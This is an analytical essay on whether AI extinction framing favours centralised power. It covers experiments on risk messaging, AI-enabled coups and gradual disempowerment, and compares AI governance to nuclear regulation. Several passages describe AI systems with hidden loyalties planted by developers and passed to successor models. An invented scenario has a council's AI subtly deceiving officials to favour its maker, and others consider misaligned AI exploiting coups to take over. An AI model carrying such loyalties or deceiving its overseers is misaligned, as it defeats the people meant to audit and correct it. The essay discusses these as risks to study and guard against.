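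Across the 25 texts, passages about catastrophe overlapped with the theme of regulation 19 times and never with militarisation, while passages about an adversary overlapped with militarisation 18 times and with regulation once. Catastrophe also overlapped with "control" 41 times. This could support the critics, but the word can mean keeping an AI under control as well as controlling the people who build it. The pattern fits the events of June 2026, when officials who withdrew a model worldwide cited foreign military intelligence.

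The article does support the critics on the most extreme policies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a duty to report test results can be part of normal politics, as similar duties are for medicines and aircraft. But they expect someone would have to securitise AI before a government or international agency could register, monitor and control every AI above a certain capability. This judgement is plausible, but their counts of themes don't test it.

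The researchers chose the 25 texts themselves, and some of their classifications are debatable. They class the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence on extinction as threat-based, partly because they think it goes beyond conventional risk management, although it names no measure. Both researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the research. A larger problem is that they studied speakers rather than audiences, and securitisation succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim.

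### The same word in three systems

Institutions also affect what happens after a government accepts that AI is dangerous. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) analysed laws, executive orders and strategies from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. It identified terms that appeared together within a sliding 15-word window more often than chance would predict. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and a score of 1 means they always appear together.

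| | Terms most closely tied to "safety" | Most influential terms in the network |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, notified body, quality management |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment, finance |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Generated content, labelling, content |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the European Union treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make more reliable in each sector, and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. If they are right, the same alarm about AI could strengthen a single authority in one country and many separate regulators in another.

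However, the closest association in the American texts, with "robustness", seems to depend on a single mention. The word appears in only 15 windows, and one mention is enough to produce 15 as the program moves past it. The association with "reliability" also seems to depend on a single mention. "Harm" appears in 657 windows, but its score is only 0.18. The European link with health is much better supported, since "health" appears in 975 windows. In Chinese, *anquan* means both safety and security, which accounts for some of the overlap between them.

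Guo and Zhang start from the view that governments have securitised AI and examine what followed. They track words such as "safety" and "risk", so they can't isolate the effect of talking about extinction. They also warn that policy texts may differ from what officials do. The American texts spread authority across education, employment and finance, but a single department took Fable 5 offline in 2026.

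### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The largest experiments on the existential-risk frame test whether it distracts people from other harms, such as biased hiring programs. They don't test whether it favours centralised control. These are separate questions, because someone could worry about extinction and biased hiring equally and want one agency to control everything, or forget about biased hiring and still oppose any new authority. In the version of the distraction argument that Swoboda and colleagues analyse, only the claim that technology executives dominate policy discussion has much to do with power.

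*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, on AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in tone from affecting the results.

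The table gives the average effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
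| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem slightly more possible, with a rise of 0.28, or 7 per cent of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, the rise was not statistically significant after the correction.

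Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. The best evidence that the existential-risk frame distracts people from these harms is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, but this narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the first experiment, the existential headlines made immediate harms seem more possible. In the third, participants in every group thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them.

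This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget present dangers. It is weaker evidence about legislators because, unlike a voter, a committee with time for one hearing has to choose which risk to discuss. Participants also answered after a single brief exposure, and years of similar headlines might have a different effect.

Hoes and Gilardi also came close to testing support for centralisation. Their second experiment measured support for AI governance and policies, but the article reports no result for that measure. The data are public, so other researchers could analyse them. But unless the questions named particular powers and who would hold them, researchers could not distinguish support for a central licensing agency from support for regulation in general.

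### Messages that leave people cold

If warnings of extinction are a poor way to rouse the public, the existential-risk frame is unlikely to get into law through popular demand. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

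Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from general psychology for why the extinction messages did badly. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The message test didn't measure any of these, so it doesn't show whether they explain the result.

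A survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work, also suggests that AI itself is a low priority. In June 2025 the foundation questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 57 per cent worried about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships.

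The researchers work for advocacy, communications and policy groups, and want the public to demand rules on AI. They accept that extinction is a real danger, so hostility to the frame doesn't explain their result. A more serious limit is that their method only ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than signing a petition or calling a representative.

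A longer discussion may have more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered surveys before and after a talk and debate at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

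The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, and there was no comparison group. The questions covered the size of the risk, people's confidence in their estimates and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. Agreement on the last point rose only from 93 to 96 per cent, and someone who agrees may still oppose a licensing agency.

The existential-risk frame could favour centralised control even if the public is indifferent to it, because the audience for a securitising claim can be a political elite. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues that few voters care about. A minister who fears extinction might therefore have more influence than millions of people who don't. But Trippenbach and colleagues also hope that worry about jobs and children will create demand for structural measures against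 AI risk. If it did, a government could gain considerable power over AI because of those worries rather than fear of extinction.

### The missing experiment

No known experiment varies the extinction frame and then measures support for licensing, bans, surveillance or emergency powers. Some studies address part of this question. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether perceived risk and trust predict support for slowing AI down or banning some advanced systems. But the survey didn't change what people believed about the risk, so a link between worry and support for bans could mean that worry causes the support, or that a general distrust of technology causes both.

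Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa and colleagues varied how AI was framed in an online experiment. Negative messages about AI's effect on the environment increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. So a short message can change opinions on AI policy without mentioning extinction.

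To test the claim about centralisation, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of five articles:

- **Extinction:** AI escapes human control and kills everyone.
- **Survivable disaster:** criminals use AI to shut down hospitals and power stations, and thousands of people die.
- **Foreign enemy:** a hostile state steals a powerful model for its army.
- **Present harm:** a faulty program cuts off benefits to families who are entitled to them.
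- **No danger:** companies train AI models on large collections of text.

The four warnings should have the same length, author and tone, and none should recommend a policy. If only the extinction warning mentioned a treaty, its readers might support one because they had just read about it. The warnings should also give the same probability of harm. Otherwise, differences in readers' responses could come from how likely the danger is rather than how bad it is.

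Participants would then rate several proposals, each randomly combining a power, an authority to hold it and a set of checks. The power might be to demand test results, license models, ban large training runs, track researchers or order an emergency shutdown. The authority might be one national agency, several independent regulators or an international body. The checks might include appeals to a court and an expiry date, or there might be none. Varying these features separately would distinguish a wish for strict rules from a wish for concentrated power. Before participants read an article, the researchers could ask them, as the survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does, whether countries should cooperate on global problems even if it means giving up some sovereignty. People who already accept that loss may react differently to the warnings.

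Suppose that 20 per cent of people who read the article that mentions no danger support licensing by one agency with no appeals, and 50 per cent support licensing by several regulators with appeals. If the extinction article raised both figures by 10 points, it would have increased support for stricter rules, but not specifically for unchecked central power. If it raised the first figure by 15 points and the second by 2, that would be the effect the critics describe.

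The critics' claim would be weaker if the extinction article raised support for a single unchecked authority no more than the articles about a survivable disaster or a foreign enemy did. Fear might still increase support for central control, but fear of extinction would have no special role. The claim would be weaker still if support were no higher after the extinction article than after the article that mentioned no danger.

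Such a result would count only if the sample was large enough. With about 1,570 people in each group, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups on a yes-or-no question. Five groups would need about 7,850 people. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for other message experiments, budgets $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, or roughly $8 each. At that price, recruiting all five groups would cost about $65,000.

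Even a clear result from the public might not apply to the people who write laws. To test this, researchers could give legislative staff the same warnings as briefing notes and ask them to draft a bill's main terms, including who may block a model, for how long, and whether the developer can appeal. But far fewer staff than voters would be available. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 14 percentage points, so the researchers could reliably detect only a very large effect.

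## AI-enabled power grabs and the view that the two problems are entangled

Some of the best objections to separating AI safety from AI governance come from people who take existential risk seriously. They can accept Acemoglu's point that a perfectly obedient AI would still need an accountable owner. But they argue that competition between developers strongly affects whether anyone makes AI safe, and that technical safety work affects who could seize power.

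Allan Dafoe set out an early version of this view in a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If companies or countries believe that the first to build superintelligence will win everything, each has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Managing this competition is a governance problem, and doing it badly makes the engineers' job harder.

Progress on one problem can also substitute for progress on the other. Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of containing a dangerous fault. If the developer tests it for a month and misses half of such faults, the chance of releasing a dangerous model is 10 per cent. If a truce with its rivals gave the developer six months, it might miss only a fifth of them, and the chance would fall to 4 per cent without any advance in engineering. A training method that halved the chance of such a fault would then reduce the risk of releasing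 a dangerous model by 2 percentage points, compared with 5 without the truce.

In other cases each kind of progress depends on the other. Rivals are unlikely to keep an agreement they can't check, so a technical method of verifying what a data centre is training could make one possible. MIRI's draft treaty would not work without ways to monitor chips.

Dafoe adds that even if a superintelligence were safe, its developer would still have to decide how to control it and share its benefits. He calls this "constitution design" because the answer would amount to a constitution for the superintelligence. Mueller's farmer and hotel owner, who want different weather, face a small version of the same problem.

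Dafoe uses the term "structural risks" for dangers that have no obvious culprit. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, new forms of warfare and climate change, but no single engineer or driver could have prevented them. Even if every AI worked as intended and nobody used it maliciously, AI might still put people out of work, make surveillance cheap or upset the balance between nuclear powers.

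The fear of races also made centralisation attractive, because having fewer competitors looked safer. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), Scott Alexander explains that people working on AI policy preferred to imagine one team with a clear lead, which could study safety at its own pace and have more time for problems such as algorithmic fairness. But a team with such a lead would also be in a very good position to seize power.

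### Three dangers and their remedies

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three dangers: AI workers could replace the people whose refusal once restrained leaders, developers could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, and a small group could have exclusive access to the best models. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, discusses the same dangers and suggests remedies, nearly all of which need both engineers and institutions.

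A leader who wants to overthrow a constitution needs many people's help, and those people can refuse. Replacing them with AI could weaken this check. Suppose an unlawful order requires 20 officers, each with a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). Twenty copies of one AI model with the same 90 per cent chance of obeying would probably all make the same decision, so the chance that all 20 obey would stay near 90 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent, but they still differ from one another much more than copies do.

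Engineers could train military AI to obey the law and refuse orders to break it. But if the president and a court disagree about what the law requires, someone must have decided in advance which of them the AI should follow. Legislators could settle that by statute, but the statute would achieve little if the AI failed to recognise an unlawful order that a plotter had divided into harmless-looking tasks, such as closing a bridge, guarding a television station and blocking phone calls in one district.

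A developer might train a model with a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly serves one person while behaving normally for everyone else. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the loyalty might eventually reach the systems that run an army. 80,000 Hours recommends auditing models for such loyalties and improving security inside companies so that a few employees can't tamper with training.

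An audit for hidden loyalties needs a reliable method, which researchers have to invent. It also needs an auditor whom the company can't dismiss for finding something, and employees who can report tampering without losing their jobs. A law against hidden loyalties would be almost unenforceable without a way to detect them, and even a good detection method would be useless if the guilty company decided when to apply it.

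A group with much better AI than anyone else might use it to hack military systems, plan a coup or persuade officials to cooperate. To prevent this, 80,000 Hours favours sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe. When it isn't, 80,000 Hours favours giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors.

This remedy conflicts with some safety measures. Limiting Mythos 5 to approved organisations may have helped defenders, but it also created the kind of exclusive access that worries Conner. Better safeguards against misuse would let developers share models more widely. Until those exist, publishing the list of recipients and setting a fixed end date for the restriction would limit the danger.

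### A coup needs an AI that its leaders can trust

According to 80,000 Hours, people who want to seize power may hesitate if they think their AI could turn on them. Successful alignment would remove that deterrent, so research that protects the public from a disobedient AI could also make AI more useful to a dictator.

A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to stage a coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take over for itself, because they have to trust the AI with a great deal of power and can't easily ask other humans to check it. The danger might be greatest when an AI seems reliable enough to use in a coup but isn't. A law that prevented coups would then also reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

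An invented scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how the two problems might combine without military force. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Three years later, the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with its main competitor. The council's economic models predict collapse if the merger is blocked, citizens' AI assistants tell them the merger serves the national interest, and the proposal fails.

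In the scenario, the council's AI has been subtly favouring Apex, and less advanced models can't detect it. An engineer would call this a safety failure because the AI deceives the officials it is supposed to advise, while a political scientist would call it a governance failure because the council relied on a company it was supposed to oversee. Fixing either failure would help, but officials who didn't know about the deception would have little reason to order an audit.

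### Losing power without a coup

People might also lose power without anyone planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent.

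Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems, meaning the extent to which an institution gives people what they want. People maintain this alignment explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions need them in order to function. If AI did most of the work, the implicit part would disappear, and the explicit part would weaken because people would have less money and could no longer threaten to strike.

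People could lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. A company might replace its accountants with AI because a competitor already has, and a ministry might replace its clerks because AI is cheaper. Neither decision looks like a seizure of power. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has automated every task, so people could be losing influence while they are still well paid.

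The best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments depend less on their people and can buy the elite's loyalty. Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. Its history suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of state revenue if they are built before the change. But Norway still needs human police officers, judges and soldiers, and a state run by AI might not.

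Using one institution to fix a problem in another can move the problem instead of solving it. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would relieve poverty, but citizens who once supported the state with their taxes would depend on it for food and rent, and officials could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, such as by tracking AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They also want limits on AI's influence and stronger human control of institutions, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop people from losing influence.

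*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and identifies an assumption they share, that AI progress continues without interruption. This matters because if progress stopped while people still did a tenth of the essential work, those workers might have more bargaining power than before, since a strike by a few electricians could stop a data centre. But the people who had done the other nine-tenths would have lost their bargaining power and would depend on the electricians to speak for them.

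Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, so on their view the existential-risk frame gives a reason to oppose central control.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the view that everything depends on alignment, and list a takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger. They think some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before AI starts to accelerate research dramatically, which is a reason to act early. To show why, they imagine the last century of history happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Aligned AI could advise politicians during such a period, but the politicians might have no time to negotiate a constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centres and the chip supply across democratic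 countries now, which is the opposite of merging everything into one project.

### Is some concentration necessary?

People who worry about both extinction and power grabs disagree about how widely to distribute AI. 80,000 Hours lists several ways that concentrating AI could reduce other dangers. A developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to neglect safety, and if only one group had dangerous AI, terrorists would have more trouble using it to make biological weapons.

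The argument is strongest if advanced AI makes attack much easier than defence. Somebody would then have to limit who could use it, and would need enough power to enforce the limits. As training became cheaper, the enforcer would have to watch more people. Bostrom describes the same problem in a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, but with AI the enforcer might also own the world's most capable system.

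Seth Herd goes further in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), arguing that giving one person or a small group control of an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) may be the least bad option. Herd accepts that history suggests power corrupts, but argues that past rulers always had to fear rivals and rebellion. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence, in Herd's view, would be completely secure and could make everyone rich at almost no cost. Herd thinks most people would become kinder in that position, and that secure power "probably purifies".

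Herd blames much of the suffering under past dictators on greed and bad information. In one Soviet region, a party chief promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that output fell in later years. An honest superintelligence would have warned Moscow. Herd also discusses Russian nobles, who exploited their serfs mainly for money and, in Herd's view, rarely out of sadism.

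There is little evidence for this theory. Herd admits to knowing about Russian serfdom only from asking AI models, and no ruler has ever had the absolute security that the theory requires. The theory also assumes that engineers have already built a loyal and truthful superintelligence, and that the ruler never orders it to flatter. Herd puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 per cent. In the hypothetical example that weighed catastrophe against tyranny, central control reduced extinction risk by 8 percentage points. That figure falls within Herd's range, so the range could support either side.

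Herd wrote the essay as part of a debate on the website LessWrong with the writer cousin_it, who expects such a ruler to be terrible. One participant doubts that a ruler would improve. They describe Herd's ruler as having a constant small chance each day of asking the AI for help to become a better person, and suggest that most people wouldn't think of asking.

This result depends heavily on the chance staying constant. If it is one in 1,000 every day, the ruler has about a 97 per cent chance of asking within ten years. But if the ruler gets used to luxury and flattery, and the daily chance halves each year, there is about a 48 per cent chance that the ruler never asks, however long the reign lasts. Herd's optimism therefore depends on whether rulers stay curious about their own faults.

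80,000 Hours thinks humanity could avoid extinction without a benevolent dictator. Regulation, agreements between countries and better alignment might control AI's other dangers while leaving power divided. Trying to concentrate power could itself be dangerous because it might provoke rivals, as it does in *AI 2027*.

As a middle position, a country could have only a few superintelligent systems but require many people's consent to command them, for example by making a legislature vote on their goals. This would stop dangerous AI from spreading without giving one person all the benefits of controlling it. Even Herd says it would be much better if the small group in charge took its direction from a democratic process. But the legislators would need independent auditors to check whether the AI was really following their vote.

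### The safety movement's own power

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, criticised the AI safety community in 2024 for being "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its members tend to do things that greatly increase the community's power, such as raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, and keeping research or model parameters secret. Their motives may be excellent, but outsiders can't see them, and people who want power for selfish reasons often do much the same things.

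Ngo offers three explanations: the community cares more about results than most advocacy groups do, believes that time is short, and concentrates on influential people. He warns that other people resist anyone who appears to be gathering power, even when the arguments are good. For instance, critics attacked companies for keeping models private, and an opposing movement formed around open AI.

Ngo's most useful point is that anyone who thinks it is their job to ensure that AI goes well will see every independent person as someone who might ruin the plan, and will want to control them. The five-step argument for central control relies on the same reasoning where it requires complete prevention. Ngo suggests aiming lower, at work that makes a good outcome more likely if other people also behave sensibly. He would also put more effort into legitimacy, for example by informing the public and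 designing checks on whoever gains power.

Several people replied that Ngo worked for OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than any group of campaigners. That was true, but it doesn't refute his criticism. OpenAI's ambitions are connected to what he criticised, because people worried about AI safety helped to found three of the leading AI companies. If people enter the race because they fear it will be run badly, their fear concentrates power further without any help from government.

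In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute argues that much alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano began to develop the technique in the mid-2010s, and it helped make ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience. ChatGPT's success then set off a race to build superintelligence.

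Nielsen thinks the central danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, whether or not they kept control of it. An aligned model may refuse to design a virus, but armies and criminals can build or retrain models that won't. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an existing open model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents. He thinks alignment makes AI more profitable and safer in the short term, while governments fall further behind what the technology can do.

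The ChatGPT example doesn't show how much time the world lost. Companies wanted chatbots that didn't insult their customers, so somebody would probably have found a similar method soon. Slower commercial progress would also have done harm if it had made early models less reliable. Nielsen objects to treating alignment as the whole of safety, which he compares to a swimmer training for stronger arms until they are too bulky for racing. He denies that he wants researchers to abandon alignment.

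Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. By this test, a method that lets outsiders detect hidden loyalties does well, while one that makes a company's agents follow instructions more closely does badly, even though it might have kept an OpenAI model out of the Medicare portal. The question therefore helps researchers notice a side effect of their work, but it is a poor way to decide whether the work is worth doing.

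### Reactors and bombs

All these links are real or at least plausible, but they don't show that one institution should handle both problems. Dafoe compares indirect causes of existential risk to smoking, and notes that policies against smoking can do more about cancer than spending on chemotherapy. Even so, cancer doctors supply the evidence while legislators set the cigarette tax, and each group can do its job without the other's powers.

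Existential and everyday harms from AI need different political solutions, even if they share a cause. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that both come from concentrated power and wrongly concludes that they have similar solutions, above all slowing or stopping the companies trying to build AGI. Stopping every AGI company would not give a family rejected by a city's housing program a way to appeal.

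Nuclear technology is a good test because safety and control over use are plainly connected, yet different institutions handle them. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission once built weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated reactor safety. Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave reactor safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, partly because an agency that promoted the industry was a poor judge of its safety. The job of building weapons eventually went to the Department of Energy, while the president kept command over their use. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert reactor material to make them.

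Controls against accidents can fail while controls against misuse work, and vice versa. Japan has never built a nuclear weapon, but it had a disastrous reactor accident at Fukushima in 2011, which plutonium inspections would not have prevented. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The reactor worked as designed but the controls on its use failed, so better cooling pumps would not have prevented the test.

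The comparison with nuclear power supports having one body find faults in AI and another decide who may command it. But AI differs in ways that make these two jobs harder to separate.

| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Typical safety failure | A reactor melts down | An agent breaks into a government website |
| Typical failure of control over use | A state diverts plutonium to a bomb | An official uses obedient agents in a coup |
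| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips, but not a model's loyalties |
| Does safer technology make a better weapon? | Rarely | Often, because an obedient AI is easier to use against other people |

The last difference is the most serious. Making a reactor less likely to melt down doesn't make it more useful to a general trying to overthrow a government. The nearest nuclear parallel to alignment is the coded lock that the United States began putting on some of its weapons in the 1960s. The lock stops a thief or a disobedient officer from using a bomb, but it also strengthens the control of whoever holds the code. Engineers can design a good lock without deciding who should hold the code, but they can't treat that choice as unimportant.

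Physical materials also give nuclear inspectors an advantage. Nielsen says the supply of fissile material may be one reason nobody is known to have built a homemade nuclear bomb. A thief can copy an AI model in hours, and the owner still has the original, so nothing is missing from the inventory.

Finally, unlike nuclear inspectors, AI regulators may rely on the technology they regulate for advice. AI may write their reports, search for faults in other models and brief the politicians who decide what to do. If that AI is unreliable or secretly loyal to its maker, the institution that is supposed to correct the failure will fail too, as the council does in the Apex scenario. This is the best reason to reject a complete separation of AI governance from AI safety. Whoever governs AI will need their own safety engineers and at least some tools that don't come from the companies they oversee.

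The early history of nuclear control also shows why the two groups need to talk to each other. Dafoe writes that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the most serious plan to put nuclear technology under international control, depended on the technical brilliance of people such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In his account, the financier Bernard Baruch then distorted the plan and argued for it poorly. The scientists could explain which activities were dangerous, but they couldn't make the United States and the Soviet Union trust each other.

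A sensible arrangement for AI would have different bodies make different decisions using the same evidence. Auditors could search a model for hidden loyalties and send the same report to a safety regulator and a committee of the legislature. The regulator would decide whether the model was reliable enough to use, and the legislature would decide whom a military model must obey and what orders it must refuse. Neither the auditors nor the developer would make those choices, and the officials who could block a model would not also choose who got early access to it.

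The US arrangement is so far closer to that of the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business, contains both CAISI, which tests models, and the bureau that withdrew Fable 5. Moving the testers out of the department would make it easier for them to contradict the officials who use their results.

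The audits would have to cover the government's own AI as well. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. If a law required companies to let in auditors but exempted the armed forces, the organisation best able to carry out a coup would go unchecked.
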